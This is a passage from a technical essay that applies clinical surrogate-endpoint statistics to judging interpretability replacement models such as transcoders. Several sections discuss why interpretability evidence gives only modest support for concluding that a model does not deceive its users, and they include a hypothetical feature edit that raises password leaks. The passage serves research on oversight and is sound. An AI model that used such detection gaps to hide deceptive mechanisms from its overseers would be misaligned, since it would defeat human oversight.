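$PE$ is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate makes the effect vanish and 0 if adjusting changes nothing. They suggested accepting a surrogate when the lower confidence limit of $PE$ exceeds a level such as 0.5 or 0.75. This improves on Prentice's test because a small trial now produces a wide interval instead of an easy pass.

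The confidence interval for this proportion is nearly always wide because the treatment effect $\beta$ is in the denominator, which makes the ratio unstable whenever $\beta$ might be close to zero. According to Buyse and Molenberghs, the criterion works only when the treatment has a massively significant effect on the true endpoint, which is rare. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reports a proportion of 0.51 for one surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.97 to 5.99. The estimate was 1.34 in ovarian cancer and −0.94 in a schizophrenia study.

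A proportion of 134% is possible because $PE$ is not really a proportion. For normally distributed endpoints it equals

$$PE = \lambda\,\rho_Z\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the treatment's effect on $S$, $\rho_Z$ is the correlation between $S$ and $T$ within treatment groups, and $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of $T$ within groups divided by that of $S$. Nothing in this product keeps it between 0 and 1. A drug with a large effect on the surrogate and a small one on the true endpoint gets a large $PE$, although most people would see that as a warning.

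Common causes distort $PE$ too. In the example of robust and frail patients, the drug at first acted only through the surrogate. Its effect on the death rate was −5 points in total and +10 points after adjusting for the surrogate, which makes $PE$ 300%. After the second route was added, the effect was −15 points in total and 0 after adjustment, so $PE$ is 100% even though only a third of the benefit comes through the surrogate.

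Buyse and Molenberghs proposed reporting two quantities. The relative effect, $RE = \beta/\alpha$, converts an effect on the surrogate into an effect on the true endpoint. The adjusted association is $\rho_Z$. When Molenberghs analyzed the eye trial using the number of letters patients could read, $\rho_Z$ was 0.75, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.82, and the relative effect was 1.45, with an interval from −0.48 to 3.39. The trial supplied 190 pairs of patient outcomes for estimating the correlation but only one pair of treatment effects. Using its relative effect to predict the effect on the true endpoint in another trial means drawing a line through the origin and that single point.

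### Principal surrogates

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a criterion for surrogates that remains valid when other factors affect both the surrogate and the outcome. They gave every patient two potential surrogate values, $S(0)$ without the treatment and $S(1)$ with it, and two potential outcomes, $T(0)$ and $T(1)$. They then grouped patients by the pair $(S(0), S(1))$. The treatment cannot change a patient's group, because the pair includes the surrogate's value both with and without treatment. As *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, treatment therefore remains randomized within each group, just as it does among patients of the same age or sex.

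$S$ is a principal surrogate if, among patients with $S(0) = S(1) = s$, the distributions of $T(0)$ and $T(1)$ are the same for every value of $s$. In other words, where the treatment does not change the surrogate, it must not change the distribution of the true endpoint either. Weir and Taylor call this requirement causal necessity.

In the running example, robust patients are those whose reading never changes. If the drug acts only through the surrogate, 10% of them die with or without the drug, so the surrogate passes. If the drug also acts by a second route, their death rate falls from 10% to zero, so the surrogate fails. Both results are correct, whereas Prentice's fourth condition gave the wrong result in each case.

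The obstacle is that nobody can tell who the robust patients are. A patient who takes the drug and has a good reading might have had a good one anyway, and the trial shows only one of the two potential values. Statisticians have to fill the gap with assumptions that the data cannot confirm. (A neural network can be run both with and without an intervention, so this particular obstacle is much smaller for replacement models.)

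Causal necessity also doesn't restrict the treatment's effect on patients whose surrogate changes. A drug that improved every patient's surrogate reading but killed some of them would pass, because there would be no patients with an unchanged surrogate to compare. *Hard, harder, hardest* therefore adds that treatment should ideally have some effect on $T$ among patients whose surrogate responds. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens went further and proposed estimating a surface that gives the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint for each combination of surrogate values with and without treatment.

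### Individual-level and trial-level association

If one trial supplies only one pair of treatment effects, the obvious remedy is to use many trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues set out the standard version in 2000. For patient $j$ in trial $i$,

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}.$$

Each trial has its own average outcomes without treatment, $\mu_{Si}$ and $\mu_{Ti}$, and its own treatment effects, $\alpha_i$ on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ on the true endpoint. The $\varepsilon$ terms are how far a patient lies from the average of his or her group. Two measures follow from the model:

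$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \text{Corr}(\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_T)^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \text{Corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2.$$

The individual-level measure shows how well a patient's surrogate predicts that patient's outcome. The trial-level measure shows how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. (The full version of $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ also uses $\mu_{Si}$ in the prediction.) A regulator who has only surrogate results for a new drug needs the trial-level measure.

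A strong individual-level association does not imply a strong trial-level association, or vice versa. A set of trials like the Normal Hematocrit Trial would show a strong individual-level association, but the trial-level association would be useless or reversed.

Molenberghs reports both the older and newer measures for three diseases, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For the two cancers among them, the surrogate is the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse, and the true endpoint is overall survival.

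| | Proportion explained | $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ | $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 0.61 [−0.19 to 1.41] | 0.48 [0.38 to 0.59] | 0.69 [0.52 to 0.86] |
| Ovarian cancer | 1.34 [0.73 to 1.95] | 0.89 [0.87 to 0.90] | 0.94 [0.91 to 0.97] |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.51 [−4.97 to 5.99] | 0.57 [0.52 to 0.62] | 0.57 [0.41 to 0.72] |

The $R^2$ measures stay between 0 and 1, and their intervals are narrow enough to be useful. For colorectal cancer, the data were consistent with almost any value of the proportion explained, but the trial-level $R^2$ indicated a moderate surrogate.

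The macular degeneration row calls for caution because it comes from a single trial. The analysis used the trial's 36 medical centers in place of separate trials, and some centers had only two patients. The result also depends on how researchers define the endpoints. When Molenberghs treated both outcomes in that trial as yes-or-no events, $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ fell to 0.38.

### From an R squared to a prediction

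Suppose a new trial has measured only the surrogate. The uncertainty about its effect on the true endpoint has three sources. The new trial estimates its effect on the surrogate imperfectly, the earlier trials estimate the relationship imperfectly, and the relationship itself is imperfect. Larger trials, and more of them, shrink the first two. The third is

$$(1 - R^2_{\text{trial}})\,\text{Var}(\beta_i),$$

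and no amount of data reduces it. If true treatment effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of 10 units, an $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.69 leaves a standard deviation of 5.6 around each prediction. An $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.94 leaves 2.4.

In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed a practical rule based on the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the true endpoint. On a graph of the effect on the true endpoint ($\beta$) against the effect on the surrogate ($\alpha$), it is the value of $\alpha$ at which the lower edge of the prediction band rises above zero.

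To continue the example, suppose effects on $S$ also have a standard deviation of 10, both kinds of effect average zero, and there is no estimation error. The threshold is about 5 units when $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 0.94 and about 13 units when it is 0.69. Roughly nine trials in ten would fall short of the higher threshold, so a surrogate with an $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.69 could rarely support a confident prediction of benefit, even though that value sounds respectable. Doctors can compare the threshold directly with the effects drugs achieve on $S$, because both are in the same units.

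### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, convened a task force in 2024 to advise the agencies that decide which treatments health systems should pay for. Its report, by Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, appeared in May 2026. It sorts the evidence for a surrogate into three levels, using LDL cholesterol and death from any cause as the example:

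- Level 1 is a trial-level association. Several randomized trials show that a treatment's effect on LDL reliably predicts its effect on deaths.
- Level 2 is an individual-level association. People with different LDL levels die at different rates.
- Level 3 is biological plausibility. Knowledge of the disease gives a reason to expect that lowering LDL will prevent deaths.

The task force considers plausibility necessary but not sufficient, and holds that solid data showing no relationship outweigh a plausible explanation. It considers level 1 evidence arguably the most important for decisions. It warns that economic models forecasting longer survival from level 2 evidence are especially vulnerable to the surrogate paradox.

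The simplest level 1 analysis plots each trial's estimated effect on $T$ against its estimated effect on $S$ and fits a line. The task force considers an unweighted line unsuitable because it treats noisy estimates as exact. A common improvement is to give more weight to trials that estimate the effect on $T$ precisely, but this still doesn't account for noise in the estimated effects on $S$, or for both estimates coming from the same patients. If a trial's treated group happens to be healthier, the trial will overstate the benefit on both endpoints, and a few such trials can create a spurious correlation. The task force therefore recommends bivariate meta-analysis, which models both effects jointly and accounts for the errors in their estimates and the correlation between those errors.

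It also recommends checking predictions by cross-validation. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. The analyst deletes one trial's result for the true endpoint, then predicts it from that trial's surrogate result and the data from all the other trials. The analyst checks whether the observed value falls within the predicted interval, and repeats this for every trial. The interval has to allow for sampling error in the held-out trial, since even a perfect prediction of its true effect would differ somewhat from the observed estimate.

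Agencies disagree about how strong the association must be. Only Germany's IQWiG sets a numerical minimum, which the lower confidence limit of the correlation must reach. Technical guidance for Britain's NICE states that a cutoff may be unnecessary and that analysts should focus on the predictions and their uncertainty. The surrogate threshold example supports the British position, because the same $R^2$ can be adequate for a drug with a large effect but not for one with a small effect.

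Several agencies advise against applying a surrogate relationship to other treatments or populations, and the association may hold in trials against placebo but not in trials against another active drug. For a new class of drug, which has no trials of its own, the task force discusses hierarchical models that weight evidence from other classes by how similar the classes appear to be. These models need many trials, from at least three classes.

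### The surrogate paradox in numbers

None of these methods rules out the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate is positively associated with the true endpoint, and the treatment still makes patients worse off. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* points out that the paradox can occur even when a surrogate passes tests based on either causal effects within a trial or associations between effects.

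Here is an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Comparison group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good reading | 400 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (5%) | 96 (12%) |
| Patients with a bad reading | 600 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 120 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| All deaths | 140 (14%) | 156 (15.6%) |

The treatment doubles the number of good readings. In both groups, patients with good readings die far less often than other patients. An analyst who applied the comparison group's death rates to the treated group's readings would expect 80 deaths, 60 fewer than without the treatment. The actual number is 156, which is 16 more than without the treatment.

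To see where the harm comes from, score $T$ so that higher is better, and write $m_1(s)$ and $m_0(s)$ for the average of $T$ at surrogate value $s$ in the treated and comparison groups. Let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be the surrogate values in those groups. The treatment's effect on $T$ splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = E\{m_1(S_1) - m_0(S_1)\} + \big[E\{m_0(S_1)\} - E\{m_0(S_0)\}\big].$$

The first part is the change in survival at a given reading, which is −7.6 percentage points in the table. The second part is the gain in survival from better readings, which is 6 points. The sum is −1.6 points.

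The formula also gives conditions that rule out the paradox. The second part cannot be negative if higher values of $S$ never go with worse outcomes in the comparison group, and if the treatment shifts the whole distribution of $S$ upward, so that at least as many patients lie above any cutoff as without treatment. The first part cannot be negative if treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones at every value of $S$. The data in the table meet the first two conditions but not the third. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) attribute three such sufficient conditions to Wang and Taylor (2002). They stress that the conditions are not necessary, so a surrogate that fails one may still avoid the paradox.

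The harm in the table could come from a route that bypasses the surrogate, as with torcetrapib, but the paradox can also occur without one. For example, a trial might have 1,000 patients of two kinds. In 800 of them, the drug improves the reading, and a better reading raises the risk of death from 10% to 12%. In the other 200, a better reading would cut the risk from 60% to 20%, but the drug does not change their reading. Improving everyone's reading would prevent a net 64 deaths, so the surrogate has a beneficial effect on average. The drug also improves readings on average. Yet it causes 16 deaths, because it improves readings only in the patients whom a better reading harms.

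Chen and colleagues (2007) and VanderWeele (2013) study this causal version of the problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, summarize VanderWeele's result: even when surrogate and outcome are positively associated, a treatment's effects on the two need not go in the same direction. The treatment will not harm the outcome if three conditions hold within every subgroup defined by the common causes of $S$ and $T$: the treatment does not shift the surrogate downward, a better surrogate does not worsen the outcome, and the treatment does no harm through routes that bypass the surrogate. The example breaks the second condition in its larger subgroup. Researchers seldom know all the common causes, so they can rarely check these conditions in full.

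*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that can be tested because they involve only observed data. Liu and colleagues describe them as sufficient and almost necessary, but the conditions apply only when $S$ and $T$ are both binary.

### The chance of harm in a new trial

All such checks require data on the true endpoint, so researchers can run them only on trials that no longer need a surrogate. Hsiao and colleagues therefore consider the next trial. Study A measured both the surrogate $S$ and the true endpoint $T$, while Study B, the next trial, measured only $S$ and found an improvement. They ask how likely the treatment is to do harm if the relationship between $S$ and $T$ in Study B differs somewhat from the one in Study A.

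The procedure starts by estimating two curves from Study A, the average of $T$ at each value of $S$ in the treated group and in the comparison group. A computer then generates random variations on both curves, perhaps 500 pairs. For each pair it uses the surrogate values observed in Study B to calculate the treatment effect on $T$ that would follow:

$$\Delta^* = E\{m_1^*(S_1)\} - E\{m_0^*(S_0)\}.$$

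The share of pairs with $\Delta^* < 0$ is called the resilience probability. Despite its name, it is the estimated chance of harm, so a small value is good, although the paper's discussion once treats a low value as a bad sign. The paper also defines a resilience bound, which is a low percentile of $\Delta^*$, such as the 10th. A bound above zero is reassuring. The resilience set contains all the settings for the random variations that keep this bound at or above zero, so it shows how different Study B would have to be before harm became a serious possibility.

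Hsiao and colleagues illustrate the method with two HIV trials, using the CD4 count as a surrogate for the amount of virus in the blood. Study A had 830 patients and Study B had 352. The resilience probability was 0.014 and the bound was 0.41, so harm looked unlikely. Both figures depend on two numbers that the researchers chose, one for how far the curves may differ from Study A and one for how smoothly they vary. Raising the first from 1.25 to 5 and the second from 2 to 5 makes the bound negative. Researchers cannot tell from a single earlier trial which choice is realistic. The amount of virus, treated here as the true endpoint, is itself a surrogate for illness and death.

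When there are several earlier trials, the differences among them give some idea of how much a new one might depart from them. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate this variation from the data and then proceed as before. In their simulations, with ten earlier trials of 100 patients per group, the estimated probability of harm averaged 0.76 when the true value was 0.77, and 0.03 when it was 0.03. An older method that assumes normally distributed trial effects gave 0.37 and 0.19 in the same two cases, though the simulated data did not meet its assumptions.

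The application to real data is much weaker. Hsiao and Parast took a schizophrenia dataset, treated each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate trial, and used a short symptom scale as a surrogate for a longer one. They held out one psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and one whose patients did not. The resilience probabilities were 0.15 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Hsiao and Parast take this as support for the method because the order is right, but the standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, far larger than the difference. Some of the psychiatrists had as few as six patients per group, so chance alone could have produced the apparent paradox.

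Liu and colleagues address the other gap in the evidence, that nobody sees the same patient both with and without treatment. They look for a rescaled surrogate, $g(S)$, whose change under treatment is as close as possible to each patient's change in $T$. The answer depends on how a patient's treated and untreated outcomes are related, which no trial can determine. The method therefore considers a range of relationships that fit the data and picks the $g$ with the highest worst-case score. Ignoring the surrogate always scores zero, so the result cannot be negative. A score near zero means that the data give little support for using the surrogate when the unfavorable relationships are taken into account.

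This score measures how much of the variation in treatment effects the surrogate can be guaranteed to explain. It is not a probability of harm, so it isn't comparable with a resilience probability. Liu and colleagues allow for any plausible link between a patient's two potential outcomes, but they assume that patients with the same measured characteristics respond alike in the old and new populations. The resilience measures relax that kind of assumption. In their real-data example, Liu and colleagues tested the change in kidney function at 18 months as a surrogate for the change at two years, which is the same measurement taken six months later. Testing HDL cholesterol as a surrogate for heart attacks would be harder, because the two are different kinds of thing.

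## Stating the conclusion and what it would take for it to carry over

Validating a conclusion drawn from a replacement model starts with rewriting it so that some possible result would count against it. Every statistical test of a surrogate endpoint needs a named treatment, surrogate and true endpoint, but conclusions drawn from replacement models often come without any of these. For example, a reader can't tell from "Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the state before it names the capital" which experiment would prove the claim wrong.

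### Writing a conclusion that can fail

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim of this sort needs a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure. For the Dallas example, a claim with all of these might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- Prompts: "Fact: the capital of the state containing [city] is", for 50 cities outside California that played no part in finding the features.
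- Features: the features for each city's state and for California, listed by number before anybody perturbs them.
- Intervention: suppress the state's features and activate California's, at layers and strengths chosen in advance.
- Predicted effect in the original network: "Sacramento" becomes the most likely next token on at least 40 of the 50 prompts. Activating unrelated features equally strongly has this effect on no more than two.
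- Decision: whether engineers will use these features to find out which step went wrong when the model gives a wrong capital.

Each detail removes a way to rescue the claim later. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with other places, some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others to change the answer. A researcher who can keep increasing the strength can report almost any swap as a success. The choice of layer matters too, because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so their results show the method at its best. Lindsey and colleagues did fix their labels and groupings before measuring any perturbation, which kept them from adjusting either to fit the results.

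The predicted effect must also be one that could fail to appear. With the patching method that Lindsey and colleagues used, direct effects on features before the intervention layer match the graph by construction, so they provide no evidence for it. The network's output is a better effect to predict.

The comparison with unrelated features is needed because almost any large disturbance changes what a network does. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often than without the sentence. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in each network's activity that encoded the endorsed answer while the model explained its choice. In one model, such a direction recovered the endorsed answer with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and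 editing along it had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore had nothing to do with which answer the expert had endorsed, and comparison with the random direction alone would not have revealed this.

A numerical threshold helps for a related reason. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a threshold set in advance has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

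Few papers seem to work like this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers, including the transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. They found no falsifiability test in any of them, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. One person did the coding, and ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is. An audit of 30 papers relied on titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention such a test even if the paper had one.

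The statement should include the decision because the decision determines how much evidence is enough. Drug regulators call this the context of use. For a biomarker, a measured sign of some process in the body, FDA's *Context of Use* defines it as a concise description of the biomarker's specified use in drug development. The FDA asks for a single context of use per application, expects a description of the conditions under which the use holds, and says that the context of use determines the level of evidence needed.

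An attribution graph can be used to suggest features worth testing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a misleading graph wastes a few days of work. A graph that is good enough for that may be far from good enough to support releasing a model on the grounds that its graphs contain no sign of deception.

### Kinds of conclusion

Much of the confusion comes from using evidence for one kind of conclusion to support another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The comparison depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so part of the gap may be due to loose wording.

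Saying that a feature is present can mean only that a transcoder feature is active on a prompt, which anyone can check by running the transcoder. Usually, though, people mean that the original network represents the concept in the feature's label. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without a known right answer, nobody can verify whether such features are genuine or artifacts of the reconstruction. Lin and Liu cite some reason for worry from experiments on sparse autoencoders, in which about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

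A real feature can also be mislabeled. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it was specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They were able to correct the mistake by plotting the feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most concepts don't allow a check this complete. The best substitute is to test whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new examples, including near misses.

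An edge from A to B in an attribution graph establishes that A causes B on a given prompt, but only in the local replacement model. To establish the same claim for the original network, a researcher has to perturb A there and check whether B changes as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento".

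These results are good evidence that the Texas features influence the answer, but they don't show that Texas is the only route to it. As Joshi and colleagues explain, an intervention that changes the output shows that a component is sufficient to change it, but not that the component is necessary or that no other component could do the same. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note that a failed intervention is also ambiguous, because removing a feature the network uses may have no effect if a redundant route takes over. It is therefore much easier to support the claim that Texas contributes to the answer than the claim that Texas is why the model says "Austin".

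A claim that a mechanism is general needs evidence from prompts that weren't used to find it. For example, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested a circuit (a set of connected components that together do a task) for making verbs agree with their subjects. The circuit worked with new subjects and with 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs. It also kept working after most changes to the sentence, scoring 81 to 88% compared with 83% on the original wording. The exception was adding an adverb just before the verb. Stating this exception is more useful than saying only that the circuit is general.

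Other results are less encouraging. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, again on subject–verb agreement. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reported seven pairs of variants of the same task in which each variant's circuit failed on the other. The paired circuits shared 30 to 48% of their combined edges, against 2.6% expected by chance, so two graphs can overlap substantially without being interchangeable.

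Conversely, graphs can look different even when the mechanism is shared. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because transcoders tend to split one concept into many narrow features. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), graphs for the same concept differed at the edges from prompt to prompt, but the most predictive features recurred 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. Similarity between graphs is therefore a poor test of generality in both directions. A better test is whether a prediction made from one set of prompts holds on another.

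### Why absence is the hardest to show

Replacement models give the weakest support to conclusions that the original network does *not* do something, such as plan to deceive its users, and safety decisions often depend on such conclusions.

Part of the reason is logical. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", and one good case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. But a claim that a mechanism is absent covers every prompt in its range, including those nobody has traced.

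The method can also miss mechanisms. The transcoder may have no feature for the concept, or the mechanism may lie in the error nodes or in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. A mechanism can also depend on a feature being off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress, and a graph that displays only active features leaves them out. An inactive feature doesn't prove that the concept is missing either, since a more specialized feature may have absorbed it. Ameisen and colleagues describe the kind of feature this produces, such as one for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. When Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhymes in the other half or the transcoder had missed the plans.

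*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest of four models. It argues that the transcoders can't have caused this result, because the replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. That agreement makes a crude failure unlikely. But a replacement can produce the same token through different features, so the figure doesn't show that the transcoders would have revealed an extraction circuit if the model had one.

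It is also unclear what to test when a feature is missing. A researcher can test the claim that Texas features cause an answer by suppressing them, but a missing feature can't be suppressed. If the researcher guesses at an intervention and nothing happens, Eftekharizadeh's rule allows only the conclusion "not established", since the network may use a different route.

The evidence from finding nothing depends on how often the method catches real problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and the method finds such mechanisms a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 7.7%. If the method caught 95% of them, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues say that their methods' failure to find a problem would justify only a "very modest update" toward thinking a model safe.

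Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting mechanisms and counting how many their method finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran a similar test after finding that circuits for words of different frequencies were largely interchangeable, scoring 0.81 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is full transfer. To check that the method could detect separate mechanisms, it trained six models to use two routes, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from training. Circuits then scored 0.999 within a route and about zero across routes. An absence claim supported by such a test might read: "On these 1,000 prompts, we found no mechanism of type X, using a method that found 90% of the ones we planted." The claim would still assume that planted mechanisms are about as easy to find as natural ones.

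### The clinical terms in a network

Nobody appears to have published a version of the surrogate-endpoint criteria for transcoders, so the one below is a proposal. The closest precedent is *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), which applies those criteria to changes in AI products. The treatment there is a change such as a new prompt, the surrogate is a score on offline tests, and the true endpoint is what users do in a live experiment.

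| Clinical term | Counterpart in a network |
|---|---|
| Patient | One prompt |
| Treatment | An intervention on named features, or a change of input such as "Oakland" for "Dallas" |
| Trial | One treatment applied to a set of prompts |
| Effect on the surrogate, $\alpha$ | The average change in output that the replacement predicts |
| Effect on the true endpoint, $\beta$ | The average change in the original's output |
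| Individual-level association | How well the replacement's outputs predict the original's from prompt to prompt |
| Trial-level association | How well predicted effects match actual effects from treatment to treatment |

Suppose the output is a single score, such as the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". $S$ is the replacement model's score, $T$ is the original network's score, and $Z$ indicates whether the researcher has intervened.

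Prentice's fourth condition, $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$, now means that, given the replacement's score, the distribution of the original's score doesn't depend on whether the run was perturbed. This is extremely strict for a local replacement model. The model's error terms force $T = S$ on every unperturbed run, so the condition requires $T = S$ on perturbed runs too, at any score that occurs in both. A real transcoder is unlikely to meet this requirement. For a full replacement model, the condition requires only that the original's score differ from the replacement's in the same way with and without the intervention.

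The proportion explained also takes a simple form. Suppose that suppressing the Texas features lowers the original's score by 4, that the replacement predicted a fall of 3, and that the two scores otherwise rise and fall one for one. Adjusting for the replacement's score then removes 3 of the 4 points, so

$$PE = \frac{\beta - (\beta - \alpha)}{\beta} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} = 75\%.$$

A replacement that predicted a fall of 12 would score 300%, although its prediction is much worse. Reporting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately is more informative.

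Intervening on a particular step in the original network is a better way to find out how much of an effect passes through it. Bujkiewicz and colleagues repeat Judea Pearl's point that adjusting for a surrogate in the analysis is not the same as controlling it in an experiment. Trialists usually can't hold a patient's blood pressure fixed while giving a pill that lowers it, but a researcher can suppress the Dallas features in the original network while holding the Texas features at their normal values. Any remaining change in the answer must have bypassed the Texas features.

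Trial-level association here is measured by comparing predicted and actual effects across many interventions of a stated class, such as suppressing features on factual prompts. Matching outputs on prompts without an intervention is individual-level evidence and can't replace this comparison. Schultzberg proves for product changes that Prentice's condition can hold exactly within every experiment even when surrogate effects are useless for predicting the true ones, and that the reverse can also happen. Across 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, the relationship between surrogate and true effects was so weak that Schultzberg's decision rule would have sent every change to a live test.

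In a hypothetical example of the surrogate paradox, a company wants its model to reveal fewer passwords. The replacement usually agrees with the original on untouched prompts, and it predicts that suppressing a "credentials" feature will cut the leak rate from 30% to 10%. In the original, the same direction also helps trigger refusals through a mechanism the transcoders did not capture, so suppressing it raises the leak rate to 40%. A local replacement model could not have predicted this increase, because it holds the missing mechanism fixed inside its error terms.

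Schultzberg describes a similar problem with automated graders. If a grader is equally accurate on the old and new versions of a product, its errors only rescale the measured effect, but if its accuracy differs between them, the measured effect can change sign. Replacement models can have the same problem because researchers train them on undisturbed runs and then use them to predict disturbed ones.

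### Where the analogy fails

Researchers can perturb the original network immediately and with little effort, so they seldom have a good reason to base a claim about a single prompt on the replacement alone. The surrogate problem returns when the claim extends to untested prompts and interventions, and it applies fully to claims that something is absent. An outside reviewer who sees a company's graphs but can't run its model is in much the same position as a regulator with only surrogate data.

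Another difference is that nobody trained blood pressure to predict strokes, so the correlation between them is a discovery about the body. Researchers train transcoders to imitate the original network, so close agreement on text like the training text mostly shows that the training worked. The informative tests are those where training did not force agreement. Šekrst and Geld (2026) add in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike in every test. Ameisen and colleagues hope that imitating every layer, not only the final output, narrows the possible mechanisms, but say they can't guarantee it.

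A pill exists independently of the cuff that measures blood pressure, but an intervention such as "suppress the Texas features" has no meaning apart from a particular transcoder. Šekrst and Geld observe that the test is still partly independent, because the researcher measures the effect in the original network. Even so, a successful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one that changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant route, so its success revealed nothing about how the model usually works. Changing the input avoids the dependence on a transcoder, because "Oakland" is the same word for both models, but it requires the full replacement model, since a local one exists only for a single prompt.

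Because a replacement model is a separate system from the original network, Šekrst and Geld compare it to a model organism, a species that biologists study in place of the one they want to understand. The comparison fits the full replacement model better than the local one, because the local one copies its attention patterns from the original network.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the ideal surrogate as lying on the causal path from the treatment to the true endpoint. A replacement model's output can't lie on that path, because nothing that happens in the replacement affects the original. Prentice's condition and the proportion explained therefore lose their causal meaning and only measure how well one system predicts another. Trial-level association has always measured prediction, so it carries over best to replacement models.

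### The evidence each conclusion needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about sparse autoencoders from weak to strong. The table below applies a similar grading to conclusions drawn from a replacement model.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is present | The label predicts activity on new examples, including near misses. Separately trained transcoders contain a similar feature. | A label based on the examples that activate the feature most |
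| A causes B on this prompt | Perturbing A in the original changes B by roughly the predicted amount, and matched controls do not. Error nodes account for little of the effect. | An edge in the graph, or an exact output match in the local replacement model |
| The mechanism is general | Predictions come true in the original at a known rate, on new prompts and wordings and across a stated class of interventions. | Similar graphs for a few prompts |
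| The model does not do something | The claim names a range of prompts. The method finds planted mechanisms at a known rate. The reconstruction gap is small on those prompts, and separate checks cover attention and inactive features. | A graph without the feature, or a high rate of output match |

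## Measuring how closely the replacement reproduces the original

The easiest check on a replacement model is to run it and the original network on the same prompts, without intervening on either, and compare the results. Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction, which is how closely the transcoders' outputs match those of the MLP layers, from replacement, which is how closely the whole replacement model's predictions match the original network's. A transcoder can do well on one and badly on the other, so a published figure is of little use unless the reader knows which one it measures.

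### Four measures

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2},$$

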